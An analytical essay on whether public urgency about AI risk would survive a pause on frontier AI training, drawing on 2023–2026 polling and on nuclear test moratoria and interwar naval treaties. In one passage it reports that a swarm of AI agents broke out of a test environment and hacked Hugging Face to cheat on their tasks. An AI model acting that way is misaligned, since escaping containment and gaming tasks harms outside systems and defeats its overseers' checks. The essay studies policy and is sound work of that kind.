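In March 2023 an open letter called on AI developders to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. YouGov (2023) described the letter to 20,810 American adults on April 3, including its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69% supported it, 41% strongly. In a collection of polls from that year by AI Impacts, support varied with the question, from 49% for "a legally enforced pause" on advanced research to 80% in a YouGov poll where nearly everyone took a side.

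YouGov also asked those 20,810 people how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It repeated the question in later years. MarketingProfs reported the 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) published the 2025 results.

| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
| --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
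| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

No country has paused frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence of how public attention changes during a pause. The period from April 2023 to December 2024 may be the most useful substitute. Developers publicly released one better model after another, and fear of extinction fell by ten points. Growth in an overhang would be much harder to see than those releases were. Some of the fall may come from the order of the questions, because in 2023 people had just read about the letter and its warning. The later surveys also had only about 1,100 respondents each and a margin of error of up to four points. Even so, the figures do not suggest that people worry more simply because AI is getting more capable.

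Broader worry about AI has been much steadier. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT became famous. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and was 52% in June 2026, although Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) finds that concern among young adults has kept climbing. Overall worry did not fade in the way Downs described, but it also did not grow while AI improved enormously. One explanation is that people are regularly reminded of AI in daily life, whereas they think about extinction mainly when it is in the news.

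People can also worry about something without wanting politicians to deal with it first. In June 2026, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to choose "the biggest issue facing the country today" from a list of 16. Only 1% chose AI, and 4% put it first or second. In July, a Puck (2026) poll with the same question found that 2% chose AI and 4% put it first or second. Cost of living got 45%. Early in the year, Blue Rose Research (2026) placed AI 29th of 39 issues, but it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

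The gap between the share of voters who fear AI and the share who treat it as a priority is widest in a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In that survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### September 2026

Attention to catastrophic risk then rose within days. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes several causes. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,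 echoed the warning. Anthropic reported that some users had tried to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons. Then Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours.

Pollsters found a worried public over the following weeks:

- On September 16, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.
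- On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted development slowed but not stopped.
- On September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern about a threat to human survival at 73%. People were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others.
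- On October 8, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered an AP-NORC poll in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

These polls asked different questions, so they can't show how far opinion moved. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the best comparison over time. Concern about extinction had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports another survey, from September 18 to 21, in which 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. A pause that depended on this concern could be at risk whenever a different party took power.

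After September, Leicht's point about near-misses holds only in part. The Hugging Face hack was a real intrusion but far from a catastrophe, and it helped change the debate. However, the hack happened in the summer, and the wider alarm came in September, when people who build AI said publicly that they were frightened. People may need respected insiders to explain why a near-miss matters.

### AI in the midterms

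The congressional elections came less than two months later, and most voters had other priorities. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll of November 3, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

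Candidates talked about AI more than this might suggest. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their community. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) said that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians can evidently take up an issue that few voters rank first, particularly when it is new and most people lean the same way.

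Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, expected AI to enter politics in roughly this form, and did not welcome it. Politicians fit a new issue into the arguments they already make. Someone who campaigns against large corporations will present AI as a problem of corporate power, and someone who campaigns on living costs will talk about electricity. How much they do about AI depends on how voters feel about corporations and the economy, and people may blame AI for a rise in unemployment from any cause. Leicht thinks public pressure works well for stopping things, because people who otherwise disagree can join in opposing a bill. Leicht thinks it works much less well for producing rules that have to be precise, such as safety regulation and international treaties.

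This is a serious objection to hoping for urgency at all. Negotiators of a pause would have to settle training limits, inspection rights and a definition of forbidden research, and public anger would not help them with the details. But companies had years to agree quietly on safety rules, and the leading ones called for a slowdown together only in September 2026, when the public was already becoming alarmed.

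### What a pause would take out of the news

Some of the events that have drawn attention to AI so far would continue during a pause. In the table, a pause means a halt to training more capable models while companies keep selling existing ones.

| What has drawn attention | During the pause | Connection to more capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases of better models | Stop | Close |
| Insiders' warnings about what companies will soon build | Become rarer | Close |
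| AI agents breaking out of tests or into other systems | Continue, with familiar models | Fairly close |
| Criminals and terrorists using AI | Continues | Partial |
| Job losses | Continue, and may grow | Weak |
| Electricity bills and local data centres | Continue unless construction stops | Weak |
| Children using chatbots | Continues | Weak |

A pause would remove most of what makes people think about AI more capable than today's. Coxon's warning was frightening largely because it gave a date within the decade. If governments halted development, that date would move back, and researchers would have to warn instead that AI would be dangerous if somebody restarted development. Insiders could still report violations or complain about bad preparation, but they could no longer describe an alarming model their employer had just trained, unless the employer was cheating.

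AI itself would stay in the news during a pause. Its effect on jobs might be enough to keep it there, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology and would still be finding uses for existing models. Worry about jobs has grown quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Leicht cautions that job losses may come too gradually to cause a single shock, with slightly fewer vacancies each month. Gradual losses would still affect many people throughout a long pause.

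### Does worry about one harm carry over to another?

If attention to jobs and chatbots also kept people concerned about future AI, a pause could hold their interest without the overhang. There is little evidence that it does. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues, so about 2% did both. Since 6% ranked AI that highly, roughly two-thirds of the voters who cared most about AI did not think extinction was likely, and were presumably worried about something else. The figures are rounded, and 2% of the sample is about 60 people, but only a large error would change this conclusion.

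Worry about jobs and fear of extinction have also moved in opposite directions. In YouGov's surveys, the share of workers who thought AI would reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Fear of extinction rose between late 2024 and the same June survey. If concern about jobs had been driving concern about extinction, both would probably have fallen.

Familiarity might reassure people. In June 2025, 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly thought its effect on society would be positive, compared with 26% of all adults. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so using it may not have caused their optimism. But after several years with the same models, many users might conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

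Even when concern spreads, people tend to ask for a remedy for the harm they can see. Most voters in Jain's survey opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Leicht expects a wave of layoffs to bring unions and employers into negotiations, and many of them distrust people who work on AI safety. Attention to one danger can also take resources away from managing another. The Scholars Strategy Network's summary of Birkland's work links the shift in focus after the September 11 attacks to a decline in the government's ability to manage disasters, which became obvious when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

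The laws that followed Covid show a similar preference for immediate problems. DeLeo and colleagues examined 11 that Congress passed between March and August 2020, including one that provided $2 trillion. The laws paid for testing, treatment and economic relief, and none was meant to prevent another pandemic. Congress was still responding to the emergency, and the study ended too early to cover later laws. But an AI pause would also have visible victims, people who had lost their jobs, and they would have a strong claim on any money that concern about AI produced.

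Worry about ordinary harms can sometimes still help. People who oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their bills also slow the growth of computing power, whatever they think about superintelligence. Distrust of AI companies can also build support for institutions with a broad remit. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and a body that enforced such standards could work on advanced AI as well as on chatbots for children. Worry about ordinary harms may therefore help keep a pause in place and its agencies open, but it is less likely to lead to funding for years of alignment research on systems that nobody has built.

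### Who would still be watching

Public attention matters less if people with the power to act stay interested without it. Security officials would receive intelligence about a rival's chips, researchers and construction sites, and they are used to thinking about dangers that may never happen. Their concern would depend much more on what inspectors and spies reported than on the news. If monitoring was weak, they could stay worried for years.

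They might not share that worry with anyone. In January 2020, US health officials knew about the new coronavirus at least a week before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues cite later reporting that President Trump understood early how serious it was and played it down. Evidence of a secret training run would probably start out classified, and a government might keep it that way to protect its source or avoid a panic. Voters would act as though the pause were going well, while a few officials thought it was failing. Those officials could get money for more surveillance, which governments can approve in private, but they would have more trouble funding a large civilian research programme whose purpose they couldn't explain.

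The people who track computing power and published methods would follow the overhang most closely, and as it grew they would have more to write about every year. But there are few of them, they control no budgets, and they disagree by large factors about how fast methods improve. Politicians would see their estimates as one contested forecast among many.

A treaty could make those estimates harder to ignore by attaching consequences to them. It could, for example, require governments to meet each time estimated effective compute doubled, and either lower the training limit or explain publicly why they had not. Legislators would have to discuss the overhang regularly, whether or not voters were interested. Specialists could work out the technical details with relatively little publicity, as Leicht would prefer.

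Procedures that draw little public attention are weakest when they become expensive. Leicht accepts that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, cannot pass without strong public backing. Ordering companies to give up chips or delete profitable models in the fifth year of a pause would probably need that backing too. The companies would be following the issue closely by then, even if few voters were.

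## What nuclear test pauses did to urgency

Nuclear powers have twice stopped test explosions, from 1958 to 1961 and again since the 1990s, while remaining rivals and keeping their weapons. In between, they banned some kinds of test and carried on with others. These episodes are the closest precedents for an AI pause between rivals. For each one, this section covers whether urgency lasted, what spending it led to, and whether it ended the pause.

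### Lulling and stimulating effects

Critics of arms agreements have long argued that signing one makes a country relax while its rival keeps arming, which is known as a lulling effect. *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), by Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon, collects examples. Many come from Senate hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the chiefs' most serious reservations concerned "a euphoria in the West" that would reduce vigilance.

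An agreement can also have a stimulating effect, leading a country to spend more on whatever remains permitted. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones examined both effects in a chapter of *Superpower Arms Control* (1987), a book on US-Soviet agreements, and found that neither was automatic. The book's editors, Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass, concluded that arms control had achieved less than its supporters hoped and done less harm than its critics feared.

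Either effect is hard to isolate. US military spending fell after the arms agreements of 1972, for example, but it was already falling as the Vietnam War wound down. *Arms control agreements*, a statistical thesis on treaties from 1816 to 1987, found that governments tended to sign treaties limiting weapons when military spending was relatively low. So when a treaty seems to have made a country relax, the country may have relaxed first and signed the treaty as a result.

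Looking back in 2014, Krepon called the warnings about lulling "numerous false alarms". He also quoted Henry Kissinger, who answered them during the debate over the 1972 agreements by saying that a country should not need to keep up tension to carry out programmes its survival required anyway. People who expect rivalry to keep an AI pause urgent are relying on that kind of tension.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

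On October 31, 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a permanent test ban. The two Western governments stopped testing that day, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more explosions in early November. Each government had promised to hold back for as long as the others did, with no treaty or inspections. All three had hurried to test before the talks, and the United States set off 37 explosions in Nevada in about seven weeks.

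The moratorium halted tests, but weapons factories kept running, and the US stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961. An AI pause that stopped large training runs but let chip production continue would be similar in this respect.

Suspicion about secret testing grew quickly. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had agreed that about 170 monitoring stations on land could identify underground explosions down to about five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. Measurements from that autumn's Nevada tests then suggested that the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, so a small explosion would be easier to mistake for an earthquake. Physicists at RAND calculated that setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, might make its signal up to 300 times smaller. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen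 bomb and a prominent opponent of a test ban, used the theory to argue that the Soviet Union could test in secret.

These doubts led to a great deal of research. A panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large seismology programme in 1959, and later that year the Pentagon's research agency set up Project Vela to detect explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. Vela funded a worldwide network of more than 100 standard seismographs, and its first satellites went into orbit in October 1963. In 1966 a Vela experiment in a Mississippi salt dome measured decoupling directly and found that it reduced the signal about 70-fold, far less than the 300-fold in the original theory.

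American scientists worried that certain warheads might produce a nuclear explosion if their ordinary explosives went off by accident. During the moratorium, President Eisenhower allowed Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, to study the problem through dozens of very small, secret experiments. Each released less nuclear energy than a few pounds of high explosive. The purpose was safety, but a Soviet official who learned of the experiments could reasonably have taken them for cheating. Alignment researchers could face the same suspicion during an AI pause if they needed to train or modify powerful models.

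Suspicion also led to calls to resume testing. Teller, the Joint Chiefs and John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to test again. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. A Gallup poll in the summer of 1961 found roughly twice as many Americans in favour of resuming as against it. President Kennedy asked a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to review the evidence. In August the panel reported that the Soviet Union could have tested secretly, that there was no evidence it had, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume. The Joint Chiefs disputed the report.

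The Soviet Union then openly ended the moratorium. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his weapons scientists in July that tests would restart in the autumn. He announced the decision at the end of August, and the first explosion followed on September 1. The Soviet Union conducted more than 50 other tests over the next two months, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons.

The United States answered with a small underground test on September 15. But it was much less ready to test large weapons in the atmosphere, and did not start its main series in the Pacific until April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet resumption.

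American officials had spent nearly three years worrying about secret tests, and Vela was built to find them. But the Soviets prepared in secret for open tests, and seismographs cannot detect preparations. Khrushchev's reasons seem to have had little to do with fear of American cheating. He was in a confrontation with the West over Berlin, and his military wanted to try out large new weapons. Suspicion therefore did not end the moratorium, but it had weakened American support for the halt so much that Kennedy might well have ended it himself within a year or so.

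In a speech in March 1962, Kennedy said that the United States could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories alert while they waited for another country to break an agreement. The government had studied this option, he said, and "found it impossible of execution". Kennedy was defending a decision to test in the atmosphere, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Still, intense suspicion of the Soviet Union throughout the moratorium had not kept the United States ready for a full series of tests.

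### How Kennedy won over the sceptics in 1963

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check for hidden ones. By then the United States was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union was offering three at most.

Kennedy's administration promised four safeguards to win over the Joint Chiefs and doubtful senators, and the Senate then approved the treaty 80 to 19.

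| What the government promised | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| A large and continuing programme of underground tests | More than 700 tests by 1992 |
| Modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists | The laboratories went on designing new warheads for three decades |
| Readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere | Rehearsals in the Pacific during the 1960s, then cuts in the 1970s |
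| Better detection of violations | Vela satellites and more research in seismology |

Krepon gives the total of more than 700 tests and attributes them to the safeguards. That is about 24 a year, compared with about 15 a year between 1945 and the moratorium. Some of the later tests would have happened without any treaty, but the military had clearly not become complacent.

According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020), Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, even told the Senate that the treaty could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing. In private, he told the West German chancellor that both countries should keep expanding their forces. *The Purposes of Arms Control* says that governments often pursue agreements partly for competitive advantage, and that supporters of the same treaty often want it for different reasons.

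Cameron argues that the stimulating effect introduced the kind of instability that arms control theorists had hoped to prevent, because successive administrations kept improving their nuclear forces, partly to reassure allies and hawks at home. The theorists worried that faster, more accurate missiles could make a surprise attack more tempting.

In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer described how the American public's interest in nuclear weapons collapsed after the treaty. In 1959, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem, but by the mid-1960s only 16% did. Underground tests spread far less radioactive fallout, which had frightened many families more than any other part of testing. Relations with Moscow had also improved since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, though neither change made the arsenals smaller.

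So the treaty may have lulled voters while stimulating the weapons programme. Krepon's phrase about false alarms fits the people in that programme much better than it fits voters. Public concern also fell while Soviet missile forces grew enormously, which shows how little a growing danger does by itself to hold attention.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. So urgency did not end this restraint, partly because the sceptics had received most of what they wanted. A government could try the same bargain with AI by banning large training runs and generously funding everything else. This would probably win over some opponents, but the overhang would grow faster if the money went to chips and better methods.

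### The halt since 1992

The United States conducted its last nuclear test on September 23, 1992. Congress had just passed a law that imposed a temporary halt and then prohibited all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, so the prohibition lapsed, and the halt has since depended mainly on presidents' decisions. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, concluded in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion but has never entered into force because nine of the countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

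In 1995 President Clinton offered a new set of safeguards, much like Kennedy's, in return for accepting a complete test ban. The most important was a programme to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without testing them. Scientists would use supercomputers, powerful lasers and subcritical experiments, which involve nuclear material but produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. The programme cost about $4.5 billion a year in its early years.

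Among these nuclear cases, this programme comes closest to what supporters of an AI pause hope for, because a halt created a need for long-term research that the government has funded for three decades. The funding continued because the country still had thousands of ageing warheads that somebody had to vouch for, more than because of fear that a rival would test in secret. *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes official testimony that the directors of the laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command assess every year whether anything requires a return to testing. Without the scientists' work, those officials would have no basis for their answer. An AI pause could create a similar annual duty for alignment research, though the research would concern systems that do not yet exist.

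Readiness to resume testing did not last nearly as well. In 2003 Congress ordered the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, to be able to test within 18 months. CSIS reports that by 2024 the official requirement was 36 months, and the agency had not asked for separate readiness money since 2010. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, puts the time at 24 to 36 months for a full underground test and six to ten months for a simple one. Kennedy's government had carried out a simple test two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

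Allegations of cheating did not reverse this decline. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not observing the moratorium in line with the American "zero-yield" standard, under which even a tiny chain reaction counts as a test if it sustains itself. A State Department report in 2020 said China might have conducted such tests too, and one in 2022 accused Russia of them. For several years, officials who believed their rivals were breaking the rules let their own response time grow. They may have been right to, since they had more than a thousand earlier tests to draw on and thought their warheads worked.

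### The order to test "on an equal basis"

At the end of October 2025, hours before meeting President Xi, President Trump announced on social media that the United States would begin testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. It was unclear what he meant. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, and Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

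DiNanno (2026), the State Department's senior arms control official, said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria. DiNanno also accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and hiding its work through decoupling.

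Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the test ban treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at about the time of the alleged test. The network can detect explosions of roughly 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level, so the organisation that runs it could not determine their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that either an explosion or an earthquake could have produced, and it would neither confirm nor refute the U.S. accusation.

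Decoupling, which means setting off an explosion inside a cavity, makes the question hard to settle. According to a 2012 US National Academies review that Liang cites, a cavity in rock would reduce an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test could look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions that small at a known test site, where they have older signals for comparison, but detecting an event does not prove that it was nuclear.

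China's ambassador denied the allegation, citing the monitoring organisation's statement (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). A ministry spokesman accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. In such a dispute, each government can treat the other's suspicion as further evidence of bad intentions.

#### Where the money went

The Trump administration requested much more nuclear funding for 2027. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) and exclude another $3.9 billion that a 2025 law provided for weapons work. The NNSA planned to commit most of that money in 2026.

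| Part of the NNSA budget | 2026 | Request for 2027 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weapons work | $20.4 billion | $27.4 billion | +35% |
| Weapons research and engineering (part of the above) | $3.3 billion | $4.6 billion | +38% |
| Nonproliferation and counterterrorism | $2.37 billion | $2.39 billion | +1% |
| Research on detecting nuclear threats (part of the above) | $809 million | $819 million | +1% |

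With this budget, the administration was mostly responding to the growth of the Chinese and Russian arsenals, which DiNanno discussed at much greater length than testing. The largest increase went to rebuilding the factories that make warhead parts. If suspicion of secret tests had been driving the budget, detection research should have done much better. A programme for designing weapons faster would get $499 million, up from $305 million, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*. But the request contained no separate line for nuclear tests, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026).

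Congress also gave testing only modest attention half a year after a president had ordered tests to begin. The Congressional Research Service lists the main topics at five hearings on the agency's budget in April and May 2026. Members asked about testing policy at two of the hearings and about the production of plutonium warhead cores at all five.

Some detection work did go ahead. On September 30 the agency set off ordinary explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise decoupled nuclear tests, and NNSA (2026) linked the experiment directly to the accusation against China. The agency had run similar experiments in the same area before Trump's order, so the accusation may have strengthened the case for existing research without prompting much new work.

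People who distrust a rival do not always support monitoring it. Krepon noted in 2014 that critics of arms control had begun to block upgrades to monitoring and to oppose full funding for carrying out treaties. A politician who thinks inspections will never work may prefer to spend the money on weapons. During an AI pause, some of the people most afraid of a secret Chinese project could likewise vote against the inspections that might find it.

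#### Why nobody has resumed yet

The accusation soon became an argument for ending the halt. In August, Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, thought suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume American ones while still pursuing arms control. President Putin had already promised "reciprocal measures" in response to Trump's announcement, according to *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* from AFSA, the US diplomats' association.

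Some reports overstated the facts. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that a defence bill would end the American moratorium, but the provision it quoted keeps the ban "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". That wording repeats the 1992 law, and India and Pakistan met its condition long ago by testing nuclear weapons.

A year after Trump's order, the United States had not set off a nuclear explosion. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in October that no state was openly violating the test ban treaty, and that Trump would have to overcome substantial opposition from Congress and the public to resume testing (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry said in September that Russia was still observing its own moratorium, but called Trump's order a direct threat to the wider halt, according to the Russian state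 outlet RT (*Захарова*, 2026).

A full test would take years to prepare, which explains part of the delay. The United States also has an unusually good reason not to resume testing. It has conducted 1,054 tests, compared with 715 by Russia and fewer than 50 by China, and CSIS concludes that China would learn the most if everyone resumed. Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, has said that very low-yield tests would provide some information but are not needed to maintain the stockpile.

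The suspicion also prompted a more cooperative response. In October 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits. Supporters of the test ban had proposed measures of this kind at test sites since 2005, but some governments called them premature at the time, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it enters into force. Suspicion may therefore help produce a form of monitoring that was not established during three quiet decades, if the two governments can agree on terms before one of them tests.

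### Where the parallel with AI fails

Instruments in other countries can record the ground waves from a nuclear explosion. During a test halt, governments therefore need only suspect each other of very small tests, which would help a cheater relatively little. The National Academies' review found that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield devices, but that better designs for compact weapons would need larger tests. An AI training run produces no comparable signal, so cheating would be harder to detect and inspectors would have to rely on access to chips and data centres. Governments would also have more to fear from cheating, because a hidden AI project might be working on the very systems the pause was meant to prevent.

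Nuclear powers could also respond slowly without great risk. In 1961 the United States had thousands more warheads than the Soviet Union, so waiting eight months to begin its main test series did not put it at its rival's mercy. In Gan's main example, an AI leader that took eight months to restart could not support a pause at all, because its rival would catch up in 12 months, leaving only four to discover the cheating. Governments would have to keep AI developers much closer to restarting than the United States kept its nuclear testers, and that readiness would make resumption easier.

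The long halt since 1992 also began when American scientists had conducted more than a thousand explosions and could simulate much of what another would have taught them. An AI pause would begin while each new generation of models still brought large gains. The 1958 moratorium, which lasted 34 months, is a better match on this point because weapons designs were then improving quickly.

Finally, almost the only people who made money from nuclear tests were government contractors. Kennedy and Clinton could compensate the laboratories for accepting limits by giving them other work. Even today, the entire US budget request for nuclear weapons work is $27 billion, while the largest American technology companies are investing about 30 times as much this year. No government could fund safety research on that scale to keep AI developers content with a pause, so the companies would have to earn enough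 from existing models or would keep pressing for permission to build better ones.

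## Naval limits and the biological weapons ban

The nuclear powers mostly kept their promises during the test halts. In two other cases, a rival kept working while the United States did very little for long periods. Between the world wars, Japan built nearly all the warships that two naval treaties allowed it. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that it had promised to give up. These cases suggest that a rival's work is not enough to keep a country alarmed.

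A government may do little about a rival's work because it does not know about it, doubts the evidence, or cares more about other things. Better monitoring can reveal the work and reduce doubt, but it does not change a government's priorities.

### What the naval treaties limited

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit the total size of their battle fleets. The London treaty of 1930 extended the halt through 1936 for the three largest navies and set limits on their cruisers, which are faster and smaller than battleships. The cruiser figures below come from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

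| Limit in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleships and battlecruisers (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States partly because the treaty also limited the American fleet, and the United States could afford to build far more ships. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised this advantage, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

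Until 1930 a country could build as many cruisers as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The history blog Naval Gazing (2018) notes that this maximum soon became the standard design. Competition therefore moved from battleships to cruisers, an example of how arms agreements can encourage countries to build more of what is still permitted. Japan was first, and had started eight heavy cruisers by October 1926, when the United States began building its first.

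The US navy stayed well below its treaty limits. After talks on cruisers failed in 1927, President Coolidge's administration asked Congress for 25 cruisers and five aircraft carriers, but in 1929 Congress authorised only 15 cruisers and one carrier. The navy commissioned no new destroyers between 1922 and 1934. By a common estimate, the US fleet in 1933 was at about 65% of the strength the treaties allowed, and Japan's was at about 95%. If that is right, Japan's fleet was closer to 90% of the size of the American one than to the roughly 60% the treaties intended, although such estimates depend on how one counts old ships.

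### Were the Americans complacent?

Critics of arms control often cite this period. Arms Control Wonk quotes the writer Norman Podhoretz, who argued that the naval treaties led to "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side". In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that democracies keep to their agreements while authoritarian rivals ignore inconvenient ones, and that Japan and Germany both built far beyond the Washington limits.

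Germany never signed the Washington treaty. Japan did, but broke it by building several heavy cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, some by about a tenth when completed. This extra weight mattered much less than the ships Congress chose not to buy. A treaty limit cannot directly explain why a country builds a third less than the limit allows. The treaties may still have given Congress a false sense that it had enough ships. However, Congress also wanted to cut taxes after an expensive war, many voters were tired of foreign conflicts, and the Depression reduced government revenue after 1929. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of the shortfall would have happened without a treaty.

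The navy itself kept preparing for war with Japan. The military had an approved war plan by 1924, and Japan was the enemy in more than nine out of ten of the Naval War College's strategic war games between the wars. The treaty let the United States finish two battlecruisers as the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and the navy used them to work out how to fight with carriers. In a 1929 exercise, planes from *Saratoga* staged a surprise attack on the Panama Canal. In February 1932, both carriers approached Hawaii and launched a mock raid on Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning. Congress paid for some of this work, including a 1926 programme to give the navy 1,000 aircraft within five years.

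Navy officers whose job was to think about Japan continued their work through a decade of little public interest. War games cost almost nothing and the navy could hold them without outside approval, but new ships needed votes in Congress, where Japan was one concern among many. This is encouraging for the parts of AI preparation that a small permanent staff could do on an ordinary budget, but less so for anything that needs a large new appropriation.

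American officials knew about most of Japan's warship building. Japan's parliament voted on naval budgets, shipyards launched the vessels in public, and foreign naval officers in Tokyo reported on them. The Americans could count the cruisers, though they did not know how overweight some of them were. Congress did little mainly because it had other priorities.

### How Congress came to pay for a larger navy

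Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. In January 1932, Carl Vinson, who chaired the House committee on the navy, introduced a bill to build the fleet up to the treaty limits over ten years for about $600 million. The bill failed, even though a rival had just used force and the shortfall in American ships was well known.

The first large sum came in June 1933, when President Roosevelt used $238 million from a public works programme to build 32 warships, including the carriers *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. In March 1934 the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised roughly 100 more ships, enough to bring the whole fleet up to the treaty limits. The act provided no money, so Congress had to fund the ships in later years.

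American politics changed much more between 1932 and 1934 than the rivalry with Japan did. Roosevelt, a former assistant secretary of the navy, wanted a larger fleet, and shipyards could employ people who had lost their jobs. The shipbuilding programme was a response to fear of Japan, but unemployment made it much easier to fund.

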